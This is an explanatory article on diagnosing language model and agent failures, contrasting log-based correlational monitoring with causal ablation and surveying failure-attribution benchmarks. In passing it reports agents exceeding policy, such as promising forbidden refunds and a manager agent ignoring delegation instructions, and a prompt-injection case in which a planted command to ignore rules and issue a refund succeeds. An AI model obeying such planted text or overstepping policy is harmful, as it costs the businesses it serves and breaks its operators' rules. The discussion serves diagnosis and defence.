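# Correlational Monitoring and Causal Ablation in Diagnosing Language Model Failures

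## What it means for an input to cause a failure

Diagnosing a language model failure means finding out why a language model, or a system built on one, produced a wrong or harmful result. A language model is a program that receives text and continues it, for example with the answer to a question or the next command to a computer. After a failure, developers can usually look up the text the model received, and they want to know which part of it led to the bad result.

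Engineers can look for the inputs that cause a language model's failures in two broad ways. Correlational monitoring compares runs as they occurred and identifies inputs that appear more often in failed runs. Causal ablation removes an input, reruns the system and checks whether it fails less often. Ablation can show that an input flagged by monitoring is harmless. Understanding how this happens requires knowing what a model's input consists of and what "cause" can mean for a system that may answer the same question differently each time.

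### What the model receives

The question a user types into a chatbot is only a small part of the text that reaches the model. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) lists standing instructions, files of guidance, and memories from earlier sessions among the text that the company's software adds for its Claude models. All the text that reaches the model is its context. *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) divides context into instructions, knowledge fetched from outside sources, definitions of the tools that the model may use, memory, the current state of the user or the world, and the user's request. A component is any part of the context that an investigator could remove or swap on its own, from a single sentence of instructions to a long retrieved document.

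Components of an input can conflict. When Anthropic staff read records of their own work with Claude Code, the company's programming tool, they found single requests that contained instructions both to leave documentation as appropriate and to add no comments. If a reply to such a request goes wrong, any of several components could be the cause.

An agent adds to its context as it works. It is a system in which the model chooses an action, such as a database search, software carries the action out, and the result goes back into the context for the next choice. For a single call to a model the context may be mostly static, whereas an agent's context is reassembled, altered and compressed over and over, as Bousetouane (2026), in *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*, points out. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, writes an agent's run as a sequence:

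τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

Here aₖ is the action at step k, oₖ is the result the tool returned, and y is a score for the outcome. The agent chooses each action based on a state sₖ, which consists of its instructions, the tool descriptions and the full message history. The model's earlier choices therefore determine part of its later input, and a damaging tool result may be in the context only because of a bad decision two steps before. Shah gives the example of a support agent that reads a message with a planted command to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The money leaves at the tool call, but the agent decided on the refund a step earlier, and it read the planted command before that.

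A simpler, hypothetical assistant answers support tickets for an online shop. Its context always contains fixed instructions, the customer's ticket and a passage from the shop's help pages. Sometimes it also contains a stored note about the customer from an earlier contact. The assistant fails when it promises a refund that the shop's policy forbids. The shop suspects that the notes cause these failures.

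Real assistants make mistakes of this kind. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum et al., 2026) simulated a company's support, sales and chat systems and ran 19 models three times on each of 41 tasks. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 918 (40%) contained a violation, such as a false claim or a promise the records did not support. In one task, a customer wrote on the ticket that the company had already approved a 20% service credit, but the staff's record showed that the customer was not eligible. Stored notes may also cause failures. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for harm caused by agents' memories, includes an agent that remembers full refunds for lost parcels and extends them to customers who signed for their goods.

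### Why a failure has a probability

A run is one execution of a model or agent on one task, from the first input to the final output. A run is a failure if its outcome breaks a criterion that the investigators fixed in advance, so the same run can pass under one criterion and fail under another. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes an airline support agent that correctly told a customer that basic economy tickets are non-refundable, then offered to cancel the booking anyway, against the airline's policy, and to add a $100 certificate. The benchmark gave this run full marks because the conversation ended before the agent cancelled anything. A run like that would be a failure under the shop's criterion, which is based on what the reply promises.

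The same input can lead to a success one time and a failure the next. At each step of its reply, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. An unlucky pick early on can change the rest of the reply. In an agent, the differences grow because different actions return different results.

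Outcomes can vary substantially between runs of the same agent on the same task. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test cases without changing its configuration. The agent passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them in all five. Outcomes scored on a scale, rather than as pass or fail, also vary. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times under fixed settings. The typical spread between identical runs of one pairing was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages.

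The quantity to explain is the failure rate, which is the probability that a run on a given input fails. A single failed run is compatible with a rate of either 2% or 90%. Calling a component a cause means claiming, first of all, that the rate would be lower without it.

### Monitoring

A log stores a run's inputs, outputs and actions, and a transcript is the readable record of one run. Monitoring means collecting and analysing these records from ordinary runs without changing what the model receives. It helps to detect and count failures, and to suggest where to look for their causes.

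*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, separates anomaly detection from failure diagnosis. Anomaly detection establishes whether abnormal behaviour is present. For instance, one method catches agents that are going in circles by looking for repeated calls with nearly the same content. Failure diagnosis starts from a known failure and tries to identify the agent or step responsible. Some diagnosis methods also use only logs. One repeats the same task and gives each agent and action a suspicion score based on how it is distributed over the runs. According to the survey, such statistical evidence is a sign that a candidate is plausible, while changing the candidate and repeating the run examines its effect directly.

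For the shop, monitoring might show how often the assistant promises forbidden refunds, whether it does so more often since last week's update, and whether the bad replies cluster among the tickets with notes. All of this is useful, and such a cluster would be enough reason to consider the notes a possible cause.

### Association and intervention

Let F stand for "the run fails" and C for "the component is present", where the component might be the stored note. P(F | C) is the probability of failure given that the component is present. The shop can estimate it by calculating from its logs what share of the runs with a note failed. An association is a difference between P(F | C) and P(F | not C), the failure rates of runs that happened to contain the component and runs that did not. *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation*, which deals with medicine, defines two things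 as associated if observing one is informative about the other.

An association can be useful even if it isn't causal. If tickets with notes fail more often, the shop can have a human check those replies, and the check is just as useful whether or not the notes cause the failures.

If the shop wants to know whether to delete the notes, it needs another quantity. An intervention is a change that the investigator makes to one thing while holding the rest fixed. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(·) for it. P(F | do(C)) is the probability of failure when someone puts the component into the context regardless of whether it would have been there anyway, and P(F | do(not C)) is the probability when someone keeps it out. The difference between the two is the component's effect:

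effect = P(F | do(C)) − P(F | do(not C))

An ablation is an intervention that removes or neutralises a component to see whether the failure rate changes.

P(F | C) and P(F | do(C)) can differ because whatever determines which logged runs include a note may also affect whether those runs fail. The shop has notes only on customers who have written before. Suppose these customers more often write in anger about money, and that such tickets may lead the assistant to promise a refund with or without a note. Runs with notes then include more of these hard tickets, so P(F | C) is high for a reason that deleting the notes would not change. The difficulty of the ticket is a confounder, something that affects both whether the component is present and whether the run fails. Adding a note to a run, or removing one, does not change how hard the ticket is.

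Correlation can also make a helpful input look harmful. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) gives the example of a doctor who prefers one treatment for sicker patients. A plain comparison of outcomes will make that treatment look worse even if the two are equally good, and it could also hide a real benefit. Similarly, a note that warned the assistant against a refund might prevent failures and still appear mostly in failed runs.

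The two probabilities are equal when nothing that affects failure also affects whether the component is present. If the shop's software tossed a coin for each ticket to decide whether to include the note, runs with and without the note would otherwise differ only by chance, and comparing their failure rates would estimate the note's effect. Randomised trials in medicine use the same reasoning.

The assistant's fixed instructions are present in every run, so the logs can't be used to estimate P(F | not C) for them. Getting a comparison requires removing some or all of the instructions and running the assistant again. Anthropic did this when it deleted over 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code for its newer models, and saw no measurable loss on its coding tests.

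### Would this run have failed anyway?

An effect is an average over many runs, but someone investigating an incident often wants to know whether one particular run would have failed without the component. Philosophers call this a counterfactual question because it concerns something that did not happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces the idea to a 1748 remark by David Hume and to David Lewis's 1973 theory, under which an event depends causally on an earlier one if it would not have occurred without the earlier event.

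Lewis added that when we imagine the supposed cause away, we hold the past fixed up to that point. To test whether the note caused the bad reply, we keep the same angry customer and the same ticket and remove only the note, as an ablation does. When reading logs, this condition rules out the argument that, without the note, the customer would have been a new one with an easy question and the reply would have been fine.

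Chance complicates this definition. Suppose a bomb is wired to a radioactive source, and a dial sets how likely it is to explode. Someone turns the dial up and the bomb explodes. Turning the dial was a cause of the explosion, but the bomb might have exploded on the low setting too. Lewis therefore loosened the definition for such cases, so that an effect depends on a cause if the effect's chance would have been much lower without the cause. In the shop's case, a forbidden promise on this particular ticket depends on the note if the promise would have been much less likely without it.

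*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes the three layers of Pearl's scheme as seeing, P(y | x), doing, P(y | do(x)), and imagining, P(yₓ | x′, y′). The stricter question belongs to the third layer, which gives the probability that the outcome would have been y under x, given that x′ and y′ actually occurred. For a failed reply with a note in its context, this is the probability that the reply would have been acceptable without the note.

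### Three questions

Discussions of failures often conflate three questions: what was present in the run, what raises the failure rate, and what made this particular run fail. The log shows what was present, as far as it is complete. The second question is about interventions over many runs. The third is a counterfactual question about a single run, and knowing what raises the failure rate does not answer it.

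Courts use the last distinction. Dawid and Musio describe a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The plaintiffs had to show that the drug can cause diabetes and, separately, that it had caused theirs. The court found that they had not established the general claim for doses of 10, 20 and 40 mg. It was willing to consider the general claim for 80 mg, but found the individual claim unproven in the two test cases. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) quotes John Stuart Mill's 1843 observation that it is generally much easier to find out what a given cause will do than what brought about a given result.

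One reason is that observing the individual case more closely doesn't settle the question. We know that the patient took the drug and has diabetes, but not whether the drug caused the diabetes. Suppose experiments have shown that notes raise the shop's failure rate, and on Tuesday the assistant promised a forbidden refund with a note in its context. Some replies break the policy without any note, so this one might have done so anyway. If the shop reruns Tuesday's ticket without the note and gets a correct reply, that proves little, because a second attempt with the note might also have been correct.

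A court can't rerun a patient's medical history, but a developer who has kept the full context can run the same ticket many times with and without the note. These runs give an estimate of the chance of failure under each condition, which is what Lewis's looser definition requires. They don't show whether Tuesday's failure would have happened without the note.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, observe that research on agent failures already defines causes counterfactually but often infers them from the transcript alone. One of their examples, AgentLocate, defines the decisive step of a failed run as the earliest one whose correction would have changed the outcome. It has a language model read the log and estimate what would have happened, rather than correcting the step and rerunning the agent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp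 argue that a label based only on reading a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it.

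## What logs of ordinary runs can show

The hypothetical online shop suspects that stored notes about customers make its support assistant promise forbidden refunds. Suppose its log covers 1,000 runs (all figures for the shop are invented). The assistant failed in 100 of the 400 runs with a note (25%) and in 50 of the 600 runs without one (8.3%). A developer who saw only these numbers might well delete the notes.

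The log also records what each ticket was about. Some customers disputed a charge, and the others had simpler questions, for example about delivery times. Splitting the runs by ticket type changes the picture:

| Ticket type | Failures with a note | Failures without a note |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed charge | 96 of 320 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Other | 4 of 80 (5%) | 26 of 520 (5%) |
| All tickets | 100 of 400 (25%) | 50 of 600 (8.3%) |

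Within each ticket type, runs fail equally often with and without a note. Disputed charges are hard for the assistant, and the customers who send them have usually written before. Disputed charges make up 80% of the runs with a note and 13% of the runs without one. Ticket type is a confounder that accounts for the whole association in this log.

### Adjusting for a confounder

The raw failure rate for runs with a note is an average over ticket types, weighted by how common each type is among those runs. If x stands for the presence or absence of a note and z for the ticket type, then

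P(F | x) = Σ_z P(F | x, z) P(z | x)

With a note, this gives 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.25. An intervention on the notes would leave the mix of tickets as it is, so to estimate its result, the weights should be P(z), the share of each type among all tickets. This is the adjustment formula:

P(F | do(x)) = Σ_z P(F | x, z) P(z)

Disputed charges make up 400 of the 1,000 tickets, so the estimated failure rate with a note is 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.15. The rates within each type are the same without a note, so the estimated failure rate without one is also 0.15 and the estimated effect of the notes is zero.

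The estimate is right only if, among tickets of one type, nothing else affects both the presence of a note and the chance of failure. Suppose staff tend to write notes on polite customers, whose disputes the assistant handles better. The notes could then be doing harm that doesn't show in the table because the customers' politeness offsets it. The formula also needs runs with and without a note in every ticket type, and z must be something that the note cannot influence. If notes lead to replies that anger customers, adjusting for the customer's anger at the end of the conversation would hide some of the damage. Also, only 80 disputed tickets had no note, so the two matching 30% rates are compatible with a true difference of about 11 percentage points in either direction. Rerunning the same tickets with the notes removed would avoid confounding, even from factors nobody has identified.

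Developers can adjust only for what they recorded. Wang and colleagues compare logging systems by what they record, from timestamps and token counts to an agent's permissions and stated plans. They warn that a detailed log may not be sufficient evidence. In the shop's case, even a very long log would not answer the question about polite customers if it omitted the customer's tone.

The choice of what to hold fixed can reverse a result. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 bug-fixing tasks. Earlier studies had reported that failed runs tend to be longer, but harder tasks produce more failures and may also take more steps. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared runs on the same task, the failed runs tended to be shorter. They point out that this comparison is also confounded, because the runs on any one task come from different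 agents. A more capable agent might work for longer and also succeed more often. Neither comparison shows what would happen if a developer made a given agent stop earlier or carry on.

### Logs that contain only failures

Failed runs alone cannot show whether notes are associated with failure. In the shop's logs, 100 of the 150 failed runs (two thirds) had a note, compared with 300 of the 850 successful runs (35%). With a note in about 567 of the successful runs, the share would have been two thirds in both groups, and there would have been no association.

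Behaviour that looks like a cause in failed runs may be just as common in successful ones. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that agents tried the same tool again after about 47% of tool errors, whether or not the run eventually succeeded. Someone who read only the logs of failed runs would see many of these retries and could easily blame them for the failures.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp faced a related problem with ActBench, a set of 300 task pairs for testing agents' safety. Each pair has a harmless version and a version with an attack planted in something the agent reads, such as an outside service's response, a file or a stored memory. Service responses contained 84.9% of the 9,199 successful attacks. But the attack was also planted in a service response in 225 of the 266 task pairs they could label, or 84.6%, so the share of successful attacks would be almost the same if agents were equally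 vulnerable wherever the attack was planted.

They then adjusted for the attack method and the type of harmful behaviour. The adjusted odds of success were 1.15 times as high for attacks in service responses as for attacks in files, memories and tool descriptions, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so the data are consistent with a substantial effect in either direction or with none.

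Adjustment could do little here, because only one attack method occurred with both kinds of carrier, in 195 service pairs and 12 others. The tasks also differed without an attack, since agents failed the harmless versions 13.5% of the time in the service pairs and 8.8% in the rest. The direction of the comparison depended on which runs were included. Pakhomov and Nijkamp could find the moment when the agent first read the attack in 97% of the service runs but only 69% of the others. Among the runs where they found it, attacks through service responses succeeded less often, at 58% against 66%. They concluded that the data show no carrier effect in either direction.

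### Inputs that never vary

A badly worded line in the assistant's fixed instructions could cause all 150 of the shop's failures and still show no association with them, because every run contains it.

In April 2026 Anthropic found a harmful line of this kind in Claude Code's instructions. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. The company released the line on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so there were no earlier user logs of that model running without it. Engineers then used a broader set of tests to measure the effect of removing individual lines from the instructions. One test showed a 3% drop in performance with this line, and they removed it from the product.

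### Which runs people look at

Even a complete log can mislead if staff examine only part of it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes an investigation into three bugs that had made Claude's replies worse. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported, which kept them from examining the interactions they needed. Users who report conversations may differ from other users in whether they notice an error and how much they care about it.

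Selecting which runs to review can reverse an association. Suppose the shop's staff distrust the notes, so they review every run with a note and every failed run. They read 450 runs: 400 with notes, of which 100 failed, and 50 without notes, all of which failed. Among these runs, the failure rate is 25% with a note and 100% without one. The notes appear to prevent failures only because the staff left out successful runs without notes.

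### Testing many fields at once

A log may have dozens of fields, and some will be associated with failure by chance. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about one in twenty unrelated fields will show a statistically significant association.

Mehtiyev and Assunção compared 12 tasks that no agent solved with 25 that every agent solved. All the tasks needed only a small fix, so the size of the fix could not explain the difference. Five of 90 task features passed the significance threshold, and chance would produce four or five, but it would be wrong to dismiss all five for that reason.

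Three of them had p-values of 0.003 or below, which would rarely happen by chance among 90 features, and all three concern how much the task's tests demand. But these differences were no longer significant among the very smallest fixes, where there were fewer tasks to compare. A developer who finds a promising field this way can test that field alone on a fresh batch of runs.

### Errors that change later inputs

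In an agent's log, an input may accompany failure only because the run had already gone wrong. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie et al., 2025) describes a team of agents that had to find the volume of a fish bag calculated in a University of Leicester paper. At step 3, an agent searched the web with an inaccurate description and got the wrong results, which misdirected the steps that followed. It made another poor search at step 21. Between the two searches, one step in the log contained the words "Error" and "file not found". A language model that read the log blamed that step, although the run had already gone wrong at step 3.

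Confusing a symptom with its cause is common. In *AgentTrace* (2026), a language model reading logs made 173 wrong diagnoses, and in 47% of them it picked the step where the error became visible. Statistics computed from logs have the same weakness. If bad searches usually lead to missing files, both will be associated with failure, and the missing file may have the stronger association because it is closer to the end of the run.

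### Ranking suspects

Some methods use logs to rank the possible causes of a failure automatically. Spectrum-based fault localisation comes from ordinary software engineering. It runs a program on many tests and scores each part of the program by how often it was active in failed and successful tests. One of its formulas, called Kulczynski2, is

score = ½ × [a / (a + b) + a / (a + c)]

where a is the number of failed runs that contain the item, b the number of failed runs without it, and c the number of successful runs with it. The first fraction is the share of failures that contain the item, and the second is the failure rate when it is present.

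The shop's notes score ½ × (100/150 + 100/400) = 0.46. The fixed instructions score higher, ½ × (150/150 + 150/1000) = 0.58, even though the log can't show any association between them and failure. Ochiai, another common formula, reverses the order, giving the notes 0.41 and the instructions 0.39. The scores can help a developer decide what to check first, but they don't estimate effects.

Ge and colleagues adapted the approach to teams of agents in a system called FAMAS. It runs the failed task another 20 times without changing anything. A language model turns each log into a list of agents, actions and resulting states, and groups entries that mean the same thing. FAMAS then ranks the actions in the original run with a version of Kulczynski2 that also accounts for repeated actions and how active each agent is. Because every run is on the same task, task difficulty cannot be a confounder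 in the way ticket type was for the shop.

FAMAS assumes that the decisive mistake recurs in failed reruns and is rarer in successful ones. A mistake that happened once by chance may never recur. Some tasks also fail every time, which leaves no successes for comparison. A version of FAMAS that used the Tarantula formula, which depends on successful runs, found the right action in only 2% of cases. The reruns are also slow, and diagnosing one failure took 105 minutes on average.

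Causal discovery goes further and tries to infer from dependencies in the data which variables influence which others. If two variables are associated, but the association vanishes once a third is held fixed, the algorithm removes the direct link between them from its graph. In *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) apply such tests to features of each step in a run, and summarise the task and the system's settings in a set of numbers meant to capture confounders. They use the resulting graph to rank the steps by their estimated effect on the outcome.

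Ma and colleagues' proof that the method recovers the true graph, given enough data, requires three assumptions. Once a variable's direct causes are fixed, it must be independent of everything it doesn't influence (the causal Markov property). Influences must not cancel out exactly (faithfulness), because the algorithm would then find no association and omit a real link. The recorded context must also be enough to account for confounding. This last assumption is hard to accept for deployed agents. Ma and colleagues mention confounders that logs may not record, such as an outside service that slows down on some days.

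Both methods were tested on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures by teams of agents. The table gives the share of failures in which each method identified the decisive step:

| Method | Automatically generated systems | Hand-built system |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Best result from a language model reading the log | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| FAMAS (Ge and colleagues) | 23.8% | 41.4% |
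| Causal discovery (Ma and colleagues) | 36.2% | 18.2% |

FAMAS did best on the hand-built system, where the runs are longer and there is more to count. The comparison is rough because Ma and colleagues tested on only a tenth of the benchmark. Accuracy here means agreement with three experts, who studied the logs and agreed on the decisive step in each failure. Their labels are open to doubt because nobody corrected those steps to see whether the runs would then succeed.

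Ma and colleagues also tested their diagnoses by intervening in 50 failed runs. They had a model rewrite the step their method had identified as the cause, then continued the run from there. The success rate rose from 15.4% to 37.8%, compared with 18.3% after a random change. This is better evidence that the diagnoses were useful, though comparing against a sensible repair to another step would have been a harder test.

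Other methods build in assumptions about where errors start. FlowFixer, presented in *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), has a language model write rules for what each step should do. It scores a step higher the more of its rules it breaks and the earlier it comes in the run, because early steps can affect more of what follows. Favoring early steps helps when a failure spreads from the start, but it can give too low a score to a late step that went wrong on its own. FlowFixer then tests its repairs by running the repaired system, and it fixed 71.3% of the failures.

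Causal discovery can also be useful without identifying the cause of a failure. For *Agentic AI Process Observability*, a 2025 IBM study, Fournier, Limonad and David had a team of agents calculate 1 + 2 − 3 × 4/5 in 290 runs. They used the times of the tool calls to infer a graph of which calls depended on which. The graph showed that the manager agent had used the calculation tools itself in most runs, although its instructions told it to delegate all the work. A developer could fix this by explicitly giving the manager an empty list of tools. The graph did not show whether the manager's behaviour led to wrong answers, because the analysis used the order of the calls and not the results.

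### Rare failures and real conditions

Logs have advantages that experiments find hard to match, and the first is size. Fournier and colleagues give a rule for how many runs are needed to see something rare. To have a 95% chance of observing a behaviour that occurs in a share p of runs, the number of runs n must satisfy

(1 − p)ⁿ < 0.05

If runs are independent, 299 logged runs are needed for a 95% chance of containing at least one instance of a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs. For a behaviour that occurs in 0.25% of runs, the number rises to 1,197.

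A bug in OpenAI's coding agent Codex made the model switch languages mid-sentence. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, so a test suite of a few hundred tasks could easily have missed it. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team connected users' reports with a fault in the software that constrains the model's choice of tokens.

In the same investigation, the team used logs to choose what to test. They trained statistical models to relate the share of users who kept using Codex each hour to features of their requests, including the software version, the time of day and the hardware. They also tested each type of hardware and found that some older machines performed slightly worse, which the logs partly supported. The team stopped using those machines. The logs alone would have been weak evidence, since people who use Codex at different hours or on different plans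 may leave for other reasons.

Logs also cover conditions that developers did not think to test, so Google designed a tool, AQuA, to look for recurring failures in agents' sessions with real users. InfoQ's *Google Open Sources Ambient Quality Agent (AQuA)* (2026) reports a trial in which developers changed an agent's instructions to fix failures found by monitoring, then tested the changes by replaying 32 sessions. The agent bypassed seat selection in two sessions, down from 15, and left out dietary preferences in none, down from seven.

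### Natural experiments

Ordinary operation sometimes produces a natural experiment, in which something unrelated to the chance of failure determines which runs contain a component. The resulting comparison can be almost as good as one from a deliberate experiment. The best case is a randomised rollout, in which software assigns a change to users or requests at random, as in the coin toss for the shop's notes. If the shop tosses the coin only for customers who have a stored note, four in five of the tickets are disputed charges. About 25% of runs should then fail with or without the note if notes have no effect.

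Researchers also use the term for comparisons without random assignment. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared coding agents that had the same language model but different surrounding software, and agents that had the same software but different models. Agents with the same model agreed on which tasks they solved much more often than agents with the same software, and Mehtiyev and Assunção concluded that the model matters most. But the pairings came from teams' submissions to a public leaderboard, and a team that chooses a stronger model might also put more work into the rest of its agent.

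A change that reaches everyone on one date allows a comparison of before and after, provided that nothing else changed at the same time. Anthropic's problems with Claude Code in spring 2026 show how easily that condition fails. As Anthropic reports, it made three harmful changes that overlapped or followed closely:

- On March 4, it lowered the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster. It reversed this on April 7.
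- On March 26, it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful. Engineers fixed the bug on April 10.
- On April 16, it added the limits on the length of replies, which it removed on April 20.

Each change affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first the company could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. Two unrelated internal experiments also made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce.

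Comparing all sessions before and after a single date would have mixed these changes together. To measure the bug's effect, it would be better to compare how much performance changed on March 26 in sessions that had been idle for an hour with how much it changed in other sessions. This method, called difference-in-differences, works even if idle sessions were already worse, and it cancels out anything that affected both groups equally. It assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the bug.

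Anthropic has since promised to release changes that might reduce quality gradually. During such a release, only some users have the change, so a difference between them and other users can show up before everyone is affected. If the company picks the first users at random, this difference estimates the effect of the change. If it starts with volunteers, it must again adjust for confounders, because volunteers may use the tool for harder work.

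## Diagnosis by reading transcripts

Statistics computed from logs need many runs, but most diagnoses start with a single failed run. Someone reads the transcript and names the step that went wrong or the type of mistake. Agents' transcripts are long, so developers often give this job to a judge model, a language model that labels or grades transcripts.

*EgoUseBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate websites, follows the usual procedure. A program checked the final state of each website and found 1,505 failed runs. A judge model then read the records of these runs, picked the decisive step in each and assigned the error to one of five categories, such as perception or verification. It could leave a run unlabelled if there was too little evidence, and a person labelled some of the uncertain cases from summaries. This produced labels for 1,263 failures. Sometimes people do all the reading,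 as in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), where reviewers read 263 failures and labelled each with the earliest mistake that the evidence supported as an explanation.

Suppose a judge model reads one of the shop's 100 failed runs that contain a note. The note says that the customer received a refund last spring, and the assistant's reply promises another, so the judge attributes the failure to the note. That explanation is sensible, but the transcript contains only one reply to the ticket and doesn't show what the assistant would have written without the note.

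### The decisive step

Researchers call this task failure attribution. Most of them define the decisive step as AgentLocate does, as the earliest one whose correction would have changed the outcome. If Yₖ is the outcome after someone corrects the action aₖ at step k and lets the agent continue, then

decisive step = the smallest k for which aₖ is wrong and Yₖ is a success

A judge that reads only the transcript has to guess Yₖ, and *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the result an untested hypothesis.

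The definition also leaves open how often an agent must succeed after a correction, and which correction to use. If an agent succeeds in six of ten continuations after a correction, Yₖ has a probability, and someone has to decide how high it must be. A wrong step can also have several possible corrections. If the shop's assistant looked up the wrong order, it could have looked up the right one or asked the customer which order they meant, and the two might not lead to the same reply. A label that consists of a single step number doesn't include the required probability or the correction used.

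### How often judges agree with experts

Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, was built to measure how well judge models diagnose failures by reading transcripts. Ge and colleagues, among others, also tested their log-based methods on it. Its transcripts come from 127 systems, and the judge has to name the agent and the step that experts held responsible for each failure. Transcripts average 9 steps for the automatically generated systems and 29 for the hand-built system.

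The models of 2025 often named the right agent but seldom the right step. *AgenTracer* (2025) reports 3.4% step accuracy for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the hand-built system, which is no better than choosing a step at random. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested newer models:

| Judge model | Agent, generated systems | Step, generated systems | Agent, hand-built system | Step, hand-built system |
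|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (*AgenTracer*) | 59.5% | 21.9% | 37.9% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (*AgenTracer*) | 57.1% | 25.9% | 51.7% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (Zheng and colleagues) | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Zheng and colleagues) | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Zheng and colleagues) | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

Step accuracy on the long transcripts has risen severalfold, but the best judge still disagrees with the experts on most of them. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two papers used different test sets and prompts. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 transcripts. If those are the sizes, Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 on the hand-built system comes from a single transcript.

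A judge's accuracy can depend heavily on its prompt. Ma, Zhang and colleagues made two small changes to the prompt that asks a judge to read a whole transcript at once. They numbered the steps explicitly and added a short reminder of the guidance the human annotators had followed. These changes raised the step accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on the hand-built system from 6% to 24%. Much of its earlier poor performance apparently came from trouble counting steps or knowing what the annotators wanted, rather than from an inability to diagnose failures.

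### Disputed labels

The experts' labels are also uncertain. The annotators of Who&When were unsure about 15–30% of their labels and initially disagreed about roughly 20%. When Ma, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 29 of the benchmark's transcripts, they found the label uncertain in 14.

Nine of the 14 transcripts contained several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes. In one, a team of agents had to find a particular web page and made four attempts, starting with scrolling and then a calendar. Correcting either the scrolling or the use of the calendar might have rescued the run, so there is no obvious reason to blame only one of them.

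In five cases it was unclear which agent was at fault. In the calendar attempt, the agent in charge told another agent to click on a control that did not exist. The second agent clicked on something unrelated and did not report the problem. In seven cases, some of which also had one of the other problems, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step.

GPT-5 agreed with the benchmark on 53% of the transcripts with clear labels and 7% of those with uncertain ones. GPT-4o's figures were 44% and 24%. Incorrect labels probably explain part of the gap, but a run that confuses expert annotators may also be harder for a model to diagnose. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* attributes most of the judges' apparent weakness to benchmarks that accept only one answer when several are plausible, and introduces a benchmark that accepts more than one.

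Labels of this kind would make the scores fairer, but they would still come from reading alone.

### Labels made by causing the failure

Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Who&When Pro*, avoided having to guess by creating the failures themselves. They started with successful runs and proceeded as follows:

1. Replay the run exactly, up to a chosen step.
2. Inject an error at that step by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt.
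3. Let the agent continue from there without further interference.
4. Keep the run only if it now fails.

The label is the step with the injected error. The procedure produced 12,326 failed runs from 26 existing benchmarks, some involving images or video as well as text. *ReCast* (2026), which trains a diagnostic method on the text runs, reports 15 agent frameworks and 18 kinds of error among them.

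This is much stronger evidence than an annotator's opinion, since the original run succeeded and the altered one did not. It isn't conclusive for each run, however, because an agent that fails 20% of its continuations from some point will sometimes fail after a harmless injection, and the fourth step keeps those runs. Continuing the same run several times without an injection would show how common this is. According to *DeFA* (2026), the benchmark also has runs with more than one acceptable answer.

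Judges do better on these labels, at least in the part of the benchmark that *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines. That part consists of 311 runs by ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text game about finding and moving household objects. Each run has 30 steps and one injected error. GPT-4.1 identified the faulty step in 58.8% of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and OpenAI's o3 in 56.3%.

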